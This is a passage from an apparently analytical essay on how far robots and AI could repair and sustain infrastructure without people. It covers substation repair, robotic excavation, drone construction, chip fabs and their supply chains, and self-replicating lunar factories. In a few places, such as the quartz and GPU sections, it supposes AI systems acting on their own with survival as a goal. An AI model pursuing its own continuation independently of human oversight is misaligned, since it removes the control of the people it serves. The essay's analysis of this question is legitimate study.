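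Kadokawa and colleagues trained the program in a simulation that represents soil as separate particles. Deeply buried objects are harder to remove and require more particles, which slows the simulation down. The researchers therefore started with objects on the surface and buried them deeper as the program improved. The program reached a success rate of over 90% in simulation within three days, while a conventional training method was at about 20% after a week. It then used a real 12-ton excavator to remove various steel objects from open ground, though less efficiently than expert drivers.

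This is good evidence that software can handle a changing pile of soil. But the program starts only when part of the obstacle is visible, so it offers no protection against a live cable under the mud. Somebody would have to confirm that the fallen line was dead before the excavator came near it.

Long unattended runs are also unproven for this kind of digging. *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses where to dig, fills the bucket, carries the load away and returns for the next one. In tests on a scaled-down hydraulic excavator, it moved an average of 6.52 kg per cycle, compared with 2.68 kg for a fixed digging motion. Continuous work was demonstrated in three runs of five scoops each. A 12-ton excavator lifts somewhat under a tonne at a time, so clearing a 500-tonne landslide would take more than 500 scoops.

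### Designing the repair and finding the parts

Software can draft some of the plans. China Southern Power Grid (2026) claims that in its own live demonstration, its planning program took ten minutes to produce a report on a local distribution network, including a risk assessment and a recommended layout. Besides a layout, a repair plan has to specify which damaged parts can stay, and a mistake about a cracked foundation would affect every later step.

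Supplying materials is harder to automate than planning repairs. The landslide may have left enough stone nearby for the wall, and a utility may keep insulators and cable in a warehouse. But a large transformer often weighs over a hundred tonnes, and in the mid-2020s many utilities had to wait two years or more for a new one. Until it arrives, robots can prepare the foundation but can't restore the lost capacity. The road must also be strong enough to carry the transformer, so whether the substation can recover depends partly on the quality of the wall.

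### Rebuilding the wall

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, have built walls much like the missing one with an excavator called HEAP, according to ETH Board's *Autonomous excavator constructs a six-metre-high dry-stone wall*. Dry-stone walls stand without mortar because the stones lock together under their own weight. The stones can be irregular, so a builder can use stones found nearby.

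HEAP first maps the site with laser scanners and finds the individual stones. It picks up each one and holds it in front of the scanners on the excavator's roof to make a 3D model. *Autonomous Dry Stone* (2023), a doctoral thesis, explains how the planning software then finds a place for the stone. The software generates candidate positions using rules from traditional masonry, adjusts them in a physics simulation until the stone would be stable, and uses a trained classifier to judge which ones are viable. After each placement, the excavator scans the wall again because stones settle, and the software uses the new scan to plan the next placement.

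The first large wall was 10 metres long and 4 metres high. *HEAP* (2021) reports that it contained 109 stones and concrete blocks averaging 1,030 kg, and that the machine placed them with a mean error of 12.8 cm. Placing each piece took about 700 seconds, or 1,300 if the machine had to turn it over first. According to the thesis, 24% of this wall was reclaimed concrete.

The second wall stands permanently in a public park. It is 65.5 metres long, 1.8 metres thick and 6 metres high, according to *A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* (Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues, 2023). The same machine shaped 665 square metres of terraces around it. The wall has 938 pieces, and the fastest placement rate in the project was 12.2 minutes per stone, according to the thesis. At that rate, and with the same number of stones per cubic metre, a wall 20 metres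 long, 3 metres high and 1.8 metres thick would take about 143 stones and 29 hours of placing.

That would be quick enough for the substation's road. But people chose the location and shape of ETH's walls and gave the excavator a gripper designed for the job. The walls were also new. To close a gap in a damaged wall, the machine would have to join its stones to two broken ends, which the landslide may have loosened. If those ends are unstable, someone has to decide how much of the surviving wall to take down.

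Later work at the same scale has tried to rely on less information. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) points out that the stone-wall method needs accurate 3D models, a special gripper and hand-written strategies for grasping and placing. It instead uses a 12-ton excavator to dig out boulders 0.4 to 0.7 metres across, with only 20 laser measurement points to locate them. This approach would suit a muddy landslide better, though digging out a boulder requires far less precision than fitting it into a wall.

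The wall then needs fill behind it and a surface on top. Road-repair robots do little of this work so far. In Hertfordshire, the British company Robotiz3d has tried out a road vehicle that finds small cracks and seals them before they grow into potholes. On the Sydney Harbour Bridge, robots blast old paint off the steel so that people can repaint it. Both kinds of robot slow the deterioration of a working structure, but neither can rebuild one that has collapsed.

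### Building from the air

Drones could start work before the road to a damaged structure opens. In aerial additive manufacturing, a flying robot builds a structure layer by layer, like a 3D printer without a frame. The best-known experiment appeared in *Nature* in 2022. ASME's *Drone Fleet Uses 3D Printing to Build Large-Scale Structures* describes how one type of drone printed and another scanned the result, so that the team could correct errors in layer height as the errors accumulated.

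The printing drones made a foam cylinder 2.05 metres high and 30 cm across, in 72 layers each nearly 3 cm thick, and a cylinder of cement-like material 18 cm high, in 28 layers of about 6 mm. RIBA Journal reports that the drones were accurate to within 5 mm and flew autonomously, while a person monitored them and could step in. People also had to recharge the batteries and refill the material, according to Advanced Science News' *A swarm of flying 3D printers inspired by bees* (2022). The researchers used fifteen drones at once only in simulation.

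Later experiments have automated more steps, but the structures are still small. At Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, a drone printed a hollow rectangle and a hexagonal mesh from foam, building each in eight pieces and returning on its own for new canisters, 3D Printing Industry reports. Stamatopoulos, Small and colleagues (2025) added glue to drone bricklaying in *Autonomous Reactive Masonry Construction using Collaborative Heterogeneous Aerial Robots with Experimental Demonstration*. One drone sprayed expanding foam where a brick was to go, and a second set the brick on it. If the second drone failed to pick up a brick, it could try again without help.

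In the demonstration, the two drones placed two bricks. Each brick had a metal plate for the drone's electromagnet and printed markers for its camera, and the drones got their positions from a motion-capture system in the room. A storm-damaged site has none of these aids and is exposed to wind.

*Airborne construction technologies* (2025), a press release from the Swiss materials research institute Empa, reports that construction drones had no industrial use yet and needed eight to ten times as much energy as ground systems. Empa recommends using ground machines for the lower part of a structure and drones only above a certain height. It has built a site for trials outside the laboratory, with the first planned for 2025. At the substation, a drone might eventually seal a crack high on a building, but it can't carry the one-tonne stones needed for the road.

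### Reconnecting the lines

Robots already do some live-line work, which means repairing a power line without switching it off. This spares customers an outage but exposes human workers to a lethal voltage. On 25 August 2025, staff of a power company in Zhenjiang, China, used a robot to replace a damaged insulator on a 10 kV line in 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). The robot located the wires, planned its own path and coordinated its two arms. The staff chose the job and presumably brought the robot and the new insulator to the pole.

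Other robots leave more of the control to a person. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) describes how an operator in Tianshui remotely controlled a robot in January 2026 as it stripped insulation from a live wire and fitted a grounding ring, a metal fitting where crews can attach safety equipment. In April, another company in the same province used such robots at high altitude for the first time, in an area where thin air tires crews quickly, according to CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026).

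These reports show that the robots can do real jobs, but they come from state media covering state companies and give no failure rates. The lines in Zhenjiang and Tianshui carry 10 kV, much less than the lines that feed a large substation. The robots also worked on poles and wires that were still up. To replace the fallen line, a crew would have to check or rebuild its supports, pull a new cable across and tighten it. A drone often carries the first light rope over a valley, and people then use winches to pull the heavy cable across.

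The use of grid robots may grow quickly. *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, by Li, cites unnamed sources who say State Grid plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for inspection, live-line work, emergency response and logistics. The robots would cost roughly 6.8 billion yuan, or about 800,000 yuan (nearly US$120,000) each. A plan to buy robots is weaker evidence than a record of completed repairs, and the figures don't show how many of the robots could do more than inspect.

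### Testing and switching on

Before the substation goes back into service, somebody has to remove the temporary grounding and operate the switches in the right sequence. Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a system operator issues the instruction and the worker at the switch checks the nameplate and the sequence, moves the switch and confirms that it has reached the right position. An error can cut off customers or put voltage on a line where someone is working.

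Liu and colleagues automated a small part of this with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. A person in a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms, while software checked each command against a 3D model from the robot's head camera. If the tool was about to come within 5 cm of the wrong switch, the software altered the command. If the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for permission to continue.

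By the operator's count, the robot completed 10 of 12 switching operations on a pair of wall-mounted switches in the laboratory, and it never moved the wrong one. In a separate simulated task with push buttons, all nine attempts with the software ended safely, compared with five of nine without it. These results support remote switching with a person in charge, but give little support to unattended switching, because the operator chose the target and a person marked the relevant objects in the camera image before each session.

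Some robots work without an operator. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a robot hung and removed grounding rods, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials. That is a good rate if a technician can handle the failures. But if a repair needed ten such operations, each with a 95% chance of success, the robot would complete all ten without help only about 60% of the time. A robot that detected its own failures and tried again would do much better, provided the failure had not broken anything.

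### Keeping the robots working

The excavator needs fuel, grease and new bucket teeth, and the drones need batteries. Near live equipment, an electric arc can damage a robot and strong electromagnetic fields can interfere with it. If State Grid's 8,500 robots each ran for an average of one year between failures, about 23 would break down every day, and the company would need repair shops and spare parts across the country.

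Robots wear out faster at disaster sites. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a ground robot that needed new seals and tracks after a single mission in a burnt-out chemical plant. People had to clean hazardous residue off the robot before it could work again.

### Robots at real disasters

That mission took place in Germany after a fire in November 2024. Two weeks after the fire, the plant's staff discovered a highly explosive gas in a damaged reactor. To make it safe, they had to let in an inert gas, which required turning a valve at least 45 degrees. A shock could have set off an explosion, so people stayed about 200 metres away during the operation.

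The team chose a tracked robot small enough to go up a narrow stairwell and practised on a similar valve in another building. The robot could reach the valve only by tilting forward, which risked a fall, so the plant's locksmiths made an arm extension ending in a loop of metal rope. The loop could catch the valve's lever even if the operators positioned it slightly off target. A member of the plant's crisis team, who recognised the reactor on camera, guided the operators to the valve. They reached it after about ten minutes and opened it.

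The robot clearly succeeded at a task that nobody could safely have done by hand. But it made no decisions, and people designed the tool, identified the valve and planned the route. The team couldn't use its better sensors and software because they relied on Wi-Fi and lacked protection against the corrosive air. A drone meant to give a second view inside the building lost its radio link, so the team used another drone to read a flowmeter from outside and confirm that the gas was flowing.

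Robots have had similar supporting roles after earthquakes and in war. After the 2016 earthquake in Amatrice, Italy, researchers sent drones and ground robots into damaged churches to make 3D models. In Ukraine, drones record damage, and operators clear mines with remote-controlled machines, which can make a site safe for builders. A concrete printer built the walls of a school building in Lviv in 2023, but that was new construction and a crew ran the printer. People have repaired Ukraine's substations, often under the threat of another attack and with transformers sent from abroad. Nobody appears to have reported robots doing the whole job of rebuilding a damaged substation, from surveying the damage to turning the power back on.

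### Why repair is harder than new building

A builder can prepare a new site to suit a robot, with level ground, parts of known shapes, and plans that match the site. Damage removes all of these conditions. *Athena* (2026), which presents a tracked rescue robot, describes disaster missions as unpredictable by definition. One mission may only require the robot to look around, while the next requires it to open a door or clear rubble.

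Recognising objects also becomes harder. Lichtenfeld and colleagues photographed pliers, a fire extinguisher and a door, all deformed by the fire. Training images rarely include such objects, so image-recognition programs would probably perform worse on them. At the substation, the robot's software would have to identify a broken insulator under mud and branches.

Hidden damage is a different problem because the right repair depends on conditions that cameras can't detect. If the storm has weakened the ground behind the wall, the rebuilt wall will fall even if the robot places every stone perfectly. Human engineers also miss this kind of damage, but they can dig a test pit, call a geologist or ask the crew that built the road.

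The event that damages a structure may also cut off the supplies needed to repair it. One storm can cut power to the fuel station, block the road to the warehouse and knock out the mobile network that carries commands to the robots. This is a common-cause failure that affects both the machine and its repairers. Robots are more vulnerable than people in one respect, because a line worker can keep going for hours without a charger or a data link.

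A high success rate in a laboratory doesn't carry over directly to a disaster site. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) reports that experts in disaster response see reliability as the main barrier to wider use of robots. Robots would have to complete their missions with little human oversight, on ground that may shift while they work.

### Would general-purpose robot control change this?

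Much of this difficulty may come from the way engineers have programmed robots for each site. A human excavator driver can work on a new landslide without being retrained. A single AI model that learned to control robots from a large enough variety of tasks might also cope with unfamiliar sites, which would make variation between sites matter far less.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this argument. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Kadokawa's program, trained entirely in simulation, worked on real soil with a 12-ton machine. Humanoid robots could also help. Liu and colleagues point out that switch handles, cabinets and stairs were designed for the human body, so a robot of that shape could use them without alterations to the building.

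But these results come from different machines doing different jobs. A household robot can keep working after it drops a plate, but an error in a substation can destroy the robot and the equipment. Kadokawa's program controls one excavator for one task, so it is better evidence for learning from simulation than for general-purpose control. The Liu team chose not to train a new control model and relied instead on a human operator and a safety filter.

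Better control would probably help most with clearing the road and rebuilding the wall, where the material is cheap and a robot can usually correct a mistake. Machines could plausibly do both with only occasional help within a few years. AI systems might later be able to judge hidden damage if they could combine drone surveys, ground radar and test results, but someone would first have to check their judgements against many real repairs.

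The transformer would remain a problem even if the robots could do everything a skilled crew can. Without a replacement, a crew can sometimes patch the casing, dry the oil and get the old transformer working again. But if the windings have burnt out, the crew or robots would have to wait for new ones.

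## Chip factories and the people behind them

A utility may have to wait two years for a large transformer, but manufacturers in many countries can build one. Advanced AI chips are harder to get because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and it depends on machines that only one company in the world sells. A GPU whose circuits have permanently failed has to be replaced.

A data centre would need relatively few replacement chips, but making them would require nearly every kind of machine, material and skill used to make chips in large volumes. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs that lost 9% of them a year, the higher of the two rates used earlier, would need 9,000 new ones annually. If each silicon wafer yielded 50 good chips, 180 wafers would be enough. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025.

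In practice, companies replace AI chips much sooner. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on data centre construction, assumes that companies write off GPUs after three years because newer designs outperform them. AI systems with no competitors could keep using each chip until it failed.

### From quartz to a finished chip

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon. To make one, a manufacturer melts silicon in a crucible, slowly pulls out a single large crystal and saws it into slices. The crucible is made of fused quartz, and impurities in the quartz can get into the silicon.

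In *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, Goodin (2026) reports that only two companies produce high-purity quartz in the United States, both around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. An investors' newsletter, Konvoy's *Semiconductor’s Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), puts the town's share of the supply at 70 to 90%, though this figure is only a rough guide. Spruce Pine quartz is more than 99.999% pure. In April 2025 China announced large reserves of its own, but in initial tests that quartz was at most 99.998% pure, so it contained at least twice the impurities of Spruce Pine quartz.

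Synthetic quartz could replace mined quartz, but few companies use it because it costs about $200 a kilogram, compared with about $12 for the best mined quartz. The Spruce Pine mines are therefore a bottleneck mainly because of price, and a system whose only goal was survival could pay more for synthetic quartz.

The wafer then goes to a chip factory, or fab, where machines build the circuits in layers. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats it with a light-sensitive substance called resist. A scanner projects a pattern onto the resist from a photomask, a plate that carries the design. Etching machines carve the pattern into the film, cleaning machines strip off the leftover resist, and polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer. An advanced wafer spends about three months going through these steps.

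A few countries supply most of this equipment. The table's shares for resist coating and photomasks come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* and date from about 2021. The others are 2024 figures from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Equipment | Main supplier countries |
|---|---|
| Deposition machines | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Resist-coating machines for advanced chips | Japan 96% |
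| Advanced photomasks | Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% |
| Lithography machines, including scanners | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etching machines | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Polishing machines | US 60% |

A large market share doesn't prove that nobody else could make the product. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, for example, but Lin notes that they are relatively simple and that several other countries make them too.

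Lithography is a much harder bottleneck. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV scanners. Inside each one, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light, according to Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a map of the AI supply chain. TrendForce (2025) reports that a scanner weighs 180 tons and has over 100,000 components, of which ASML makes about 15%. Only the German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors. Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners* lists just two manufacturers of the next most advanced type of scanner, ArF immersion: ASML and Nikon of Japan.

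After the last layer, machines test the chips on the wafer and cut them apart. An AI chip then goes into a package beside stacks of fast memory, with thousands of tiny connections between them. The package has to pass further tests. Globaia lists the memory and TSMC's packaging process among the stages where demand exceeds production. Its map marks 32 of 109 stages as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the supply.

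### What people still do in a fab

Production inside a fab is highly automated. Sealed pods of wafers travel between machines on overhead rails, and central software routes each pod. According to ATE Central, this arrangement replaced separate, self-contained machines and changed the skills technicians need. Automation saves labour and, as in Microsoft's sealed data centre, keeps people away from equipment they might contaminate.

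TSMC employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. It has about one employee for every 170 wafers it makes a year, though the total includes researchers and office staff. In the factories, much of the work is keeping the machines running. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, reports that factory managers spend 40 to 70% of their time dealing with unexpected equipment failures.

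Finding the cause of a defect is skilled work too. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an account of how fabs use data, gives the example of transistors that switch on at the wrong voltage. This points to the thin insulating layer inside each transistor, which only one or two machines in the fab produce. Engineers then search those machines' sensor records and maintenance histories for what changed. Other faults are harder to trace. In the experience of the consultancy McKinsey, about half of the problems in corrective maintenance are moderately complex, and a team can resolve them with a quick, structured search for the cause (*Need to boost semiconductor fab efficiency?*).

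Equipment makers send their own engineers to install, service and upgrade the machines. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Its field engineers now use AI to diagnose machines and plan preventive maintenance, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. Applied Materials, an American maker of deposition machines, says a network of specialists in different areas backs up its field engineers (Applied Materials, 2018). By 2021, the company had been investing in remote support for nearly two decades. A fab that kept its own staff but lost these companies' support could use up its spare parts and would then lose machines one by one.

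A rough calculation shows how long a fab could run with nobody inside. Suppose it has 100 types of machine, with five of each, and each machine runs for an average of 500 hours before it needs a person. Somewhere in the fab, a machine would stop every hour. The fab could go on finishing wafers until all five machines of some type had stopped. The chance that one particular type has failed completely by hour t is

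(1 − exp(−t / 500))⁵,

and with 100 types, there is an even chance that at least one has gone after about 230 hours, or just under ten days. A wafer takes about three months, so the fab would probably never finish a wafer that it started on the day the staff left. The inputs are illustrative, but even if the machines ran four times as long between stops, the fab would have only an even chance of lasting 38 days.

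### Factories with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory can run production without workers on the floor. SEMI defines lights-out production as processing products automatically "with minimum human interaction", a looser standard that allows some human involvement. By that definition, it is already normal in wafer fabs but only beginning in packaging and testing.

The Taiwanese company ASE, which packages and tests chips for other firms, claims to have 36 lights-out factories. It began investing in them in 2015, according to its *Smart Factories and Automation*. At a plant in Kaohsiung that adds tiny metal contacts to chips, new technology including automation and AI raised output by 67%, according to ASE's *Global Lighthouse Network*. USI (2024), an ASE subsidiary that makes electronics, reports expanding a lights-out factory in Shanghai and increasing the number of its robotic arms by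 2.5 times.

These claims concern production tasks such as moving, assembling and testing parts. Judging how long such a factory could run alone requires knowing how many hours pass between human interventions, which neither a count of factories nor a rise in output shows. ASE has also trained more than 600 engineers in AI and automation, which suggests that people still look after the equipment. *Facing talent shortage, Taiwanese chip test firm ASE boosts automation* presents the investment as a response to a shortage of workers.

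ASE still expects to hire people for a packaging site it is planning in Kaohsiung with the circuit board maker WUS. The site should create over 2,000 jobs by September 2029, according to I-Connect007's *ASE, WUS Announce Strategic Collaboration to Build Advanced AI Packaging Hub*. That is twice the permanent workforce Meta expects at its Hyperion data centre. The companies want local support, so their forecast may be too high.

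Robots have also started to do some maintenance. Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* describes Dextro, a robot from the American toolmaker Lam Research that works alongside technicians and does some delicate tasks on chipmaking machines. Lam claims it is more precise than any person. Other robots patrol the fab and take readings, so maintenance teams spend less time looking for problems and more time fixing them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* predicts that the move to fully autonomous fabs will take time, partly because new robots have to work with old systems.

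### Two weeks without quartz

Hurricane Helene stopped production at one of the chokepoints in 2024. Both quartz producers in Spruce Pine, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, shut down on 26 September as the storm approached. It closed roads and the railway and left the area without mobile service, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production*. On 1 October, Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024) reported that neither plant had a reopening date. Hunterbrook's *We’ve Got a Lot of People Killed Here* reported from a visit the next day that both quarries were still idle.

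Sibelco's own plants suffered only minor damage. Sibelco's *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities* describes staff cleaning up and repairing the site while the company helped to clear roads, supply fuel and set up temporary water systems for residents. On 4 October, Sibelco was still waiting for power. It restarted production and shipments on 10 October, two weeks after the shutdown, and gradually increased output.

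Most of the delay probably came from problems outside the plant, since minor damage alone was unlikely to keep it shut for so long. The storm also caused a common-cause failure, closing both producers because they are in the same town. Having two producers still offers some redundancy if one has a fire or goes bankrupt. Stockpiles gave the chip industry time, and Hunterbrook warned of higher prices only if a shortage outlasted them.

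A sudden stop does more harm in a fab than in a quarry. It can ruin wafers in the middle of a step, and engineers then have to test each machine before running new wafers through it. Restarting either a fab or a quarry is much easier with people who know the site, and all of Sibelco's employees survived the hurricane.

### If every chip worker disappeared

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee supposes that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remained. He thinks restarting the fabs could quite possibly take decades. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

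Ajeya Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work before anyone disappears, because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI systems may become good enough at learning that they could manage without such training. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. Replacing the workers would save their salaries, but he asks whether the fabs would run much faster without them. He suspects that most routine tasks are already automated and that the remaining staff are there to fix machines when needed.

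SEMI's figures suggest that unplanned downtime can cost a fab up to $1 million an hour. At TSMC's average pay and benefits of about $136,000, a site with 2,000 employees would spend about $272 million a year on staff. Avoiding 272 hours of downtime at the highest rate, or about 3% of the year, would save the same amount. A company therefore has a strong reason to automate fault-finding even if it doesn't dismiss anyone.

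It also has trouble hiring. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, worries about a future shortage of engineers and technicians. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a lack of trained people also holds back plans to build more chips in America. Cotra argues that demand for AI chips will push companies to remove this limit.

### What new fabs show

TSMC's first fab in Arizona began high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024 with what the company calls good yield, meaning that a high share of the chips on each wafer work. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, started at about the same time with "very good yield". These are the company's own descriptions, without numbers, but they are evidence that the know-how can be transferred outside Taiwan.

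New fabs show little about what happens when experienced staff are lost, because they get such staff along with machines and manuals. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* relays a report that TSMC has already committed nearly all the teams in Taiwan that it can move. Arizona also started with a 4-nanometre process that TSMC had already run in Taiwan, and a year later the company's Taiwanese fabs were mass-producing 2-nanometre chips. Even with experts at every stage, more than a year passes between the delivery of a scanner and the sale of chips from a new production line, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

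China comes closer to Lee's scenario, because export controls have cut its companies off from much foreign equipment and help. Lin notes that the chipmaker SMIC has nevertheless produced 7-nanometre chips, reportedly on imported scanners of the older type. That suggests a company can learn a difficult process on machines it already has. But SMIC had thousands of experienced engineers, so it did not have to rely on textbooks alone.

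Chinese companies have found it much harder to replace the machines themselves. According to CSET, they raised their share of the world market for deposition equipment from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024, and gained a similar amount in etching and cleaning but almost nothing in lithography. In Chinese fabs, domestic suppliers provided about 35% of all equipment in 2025 but only about 18% of lithography equipment and no EUV scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. CSET cautions that market share lags behind innovation and doesn't measure what a company can do. Still, over five years of heavy state investment, and with foreign machines available to study, Chinese companies made quick progress on the simpler machines and very little on the hardest.

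### Can AI learn the work?

AI use in fabs in 2025 and 2026 somewhat supports Cotra's first reply. ASML's engineers already use AI for diagnosis, and in 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, partly to explore using AI models in its products and operations. Each time an engineer records a fault with its cause and remedy, the record can become training data for a model that works in every fab with the same machines.

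So far, though, these systems mainly help people who remain in charge of the repair. The records are also incomplete. If a technician tightens a part until it feels right and types "adjusted", the model learns almost nothing about how to do it. Cameras and force sensors on robots could capture more, but somebody has to collect that data for thousands of different tasks. Collier raised a related problem, that automating the many small suppliers further up the supply chain may be less profitable. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will do these jobs without specific training for each. Such robots would also weaken Lee's argument about fabs.

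Intelligence alone can't eliminate the time it takes to learn by trial and error. If every experiment had to run through the whole three-month process, twenty rounds in a row would take five years. Engineers avoid much of this delay by testing a few steps at a time and running many variations at once. A capable AI system could choose its experiments better than they do, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed. Mistakes can also destroy equipment, and in Lee's scenario nobody is left who knows how to make another scanner.

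Lee's estimate of decades therefore seems too long for restarting older production lines whose machines are intact. A few years is plausible if the rest of humanity works on it with help from capable AI. Decades are easier to believe for building new EUV scanners. ASML's chief executive says it took almost ten years to deliver the newest model at full specification, even though the company already knew how to build the previous generation. Copying a finished machine should be quicker than inventing one, but the people doing it would also have to relearn the work of many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

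## Factories designed to reproduce themselves

Unlike ASML, a factory that could reproduce itself without outside help would have no suppliers, so it would have to make all its own parts and the machines that make them. Engineers have mostly studied such factories for the Moon, where human labour would be extremely expensive. A mathematician gave the first detailed account of how a machine could copy itself, but did not address manufacturing.

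### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In the late 1940s the computer pioneer John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. It seems to need a complete description of itself. But if that description is part of the machine, the description must also include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's machine has three working parts and a tape. A constructor (A) builds whatever machine a description specifies. A copier (B) duplicates any description without building what it describes. A controller (C) switches the other two on in the right order. The tape describes A, B and C, but not itself.

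To reproduce, the controller first starts the copier, which makes a second tape. The constructor then follows the instructions on the first tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the second tape to the new machine and releases it. If φ(X) stands for the description of X, the machine

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

has produced another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

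The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of marks to copy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* identifies this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox. The machine's copier can duplicate the tape without a description of the tape, just as a photocopier can duplicate a blueprint without a blueprint of the blueprint. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

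If a copying error changes the tape's description of A, B or C, the next machine will usually be unable to reproduce. If the tape also describes an extra device, an error in that description can pass to every later generation. An unattended factory would therefore need a way to check its own instructions.

Von Neumann also suspected that machines needed some minimum complexity to build others as complex as themselves or more so, and that machines below it could build only simpler ones. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts if each part was simple, but he had no good estimate.

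In von Neumann's first model, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of finished parts, picks them up one at a time and tests whether each is the one it needs. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out that the machine is supplied with fairly complex parts. How hard it is to reproduce depends on what those parts are. Reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Von Neumann later moved to a more rigorous model on a grid of squares, which he left unfinished and his editor completed. It shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but not how a real machine would obtain parts such as motors.

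### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group in California spent about ten weeks on that practical problem, among others. The group sketched a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed" and build 100 tonnes of its own components each working year.

| Part of the seed | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Show mobile robots where they are | 1 |
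| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, fill in the pit with waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extract metals and other materials | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Cast and cut parts | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | Put parts together and move them | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | Install new machines and fix old ones | 4 |
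| Central computer | Control the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63 to 146 |

The seed couldn't be much smaller, because some equipment stops working well when scaled down. The acid process for extracting metals needs a plant of at least about one tonne, for example, and the design includes two of 1.25 tonnes each. The seed's mass of roughly 100 tonnes matches the payload of about four Apollo missions. NASA calls its mass estimates crude and the design a proof of principle.

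Electronics are the weakest part of the estimate. The study's table puts the equipment for making them at 3 tonnes, in brackets, and the lower figure for fabrication can't include it. One modern EUV scanner weighs more than the whole seed. Chips were much simpler in 1980, but 3 tonnes was probably still optimistic for all the machines needed to turn lunar soil into working computers.

The one-year replication time was a trial value. The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. The seed would spend its first working year unpacking. If each factory then built one copy per working year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. If all the factories cooperated on each new one, so that it started work sooner, there would be about 12,000. Both figures assume that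 no factory runs short of a part.

In the basic design, the computer runs everything. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the designers concentrated on full autonomy because it was the harder problem. NASA also considered three versions with people. Workers on Earth could control the robots directly or supervise a computer that handled routine work, or a crew could live in the factory and help it reproduce. Even the automatic version was meant to accept new designs from Earth as people's needs changed.

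### What closure requires

A factory has parts closure if it can make every component of its own machines. For matter closure, it must be able to process its raw materials in every way that construction requires. Energy closure requires enough power in the right form, and information closure requires the ability to direct the whole process. A lunar factory whose robots depended on operators in Houston could have the first three but would lack information closure.

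To reproduce itself, a factory has to make not only every kind of part but also enough of each, fast enough. If its only lathe takes three years to turn out a full set of shafts, the factory can't double in one year, even if it can make every part.

To close a gap, designers add a machine that makes the missing part. But the new machine has parts of its own, and some of those may be missing too. Suppose the original design has N kinds of part, and making each kind requires k new kinds on average. If the same ratio holds at every later step, the final number of kinds is

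N × (1 + k + k² + ...) = N / (1 − k).

A list that starts with 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if k is 0.5 and to 10,000 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, it never stops growing. Designers can lower k by using the same few motors, screws and bearings everywhere.

Robots that build robots are only a small part of a self-reproducing factory. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by 100 people. Such a plant presumably buys its steel, chips and electricity, so its closure is low even though it uses robots to make robots.

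### Why the last few per cent cost the most

Some elements are scarce. For each element, the study calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process for every kilogram of machinery it builds:

soil needed = share of the element in the machinery / (share in the soil × extraction efficiency).

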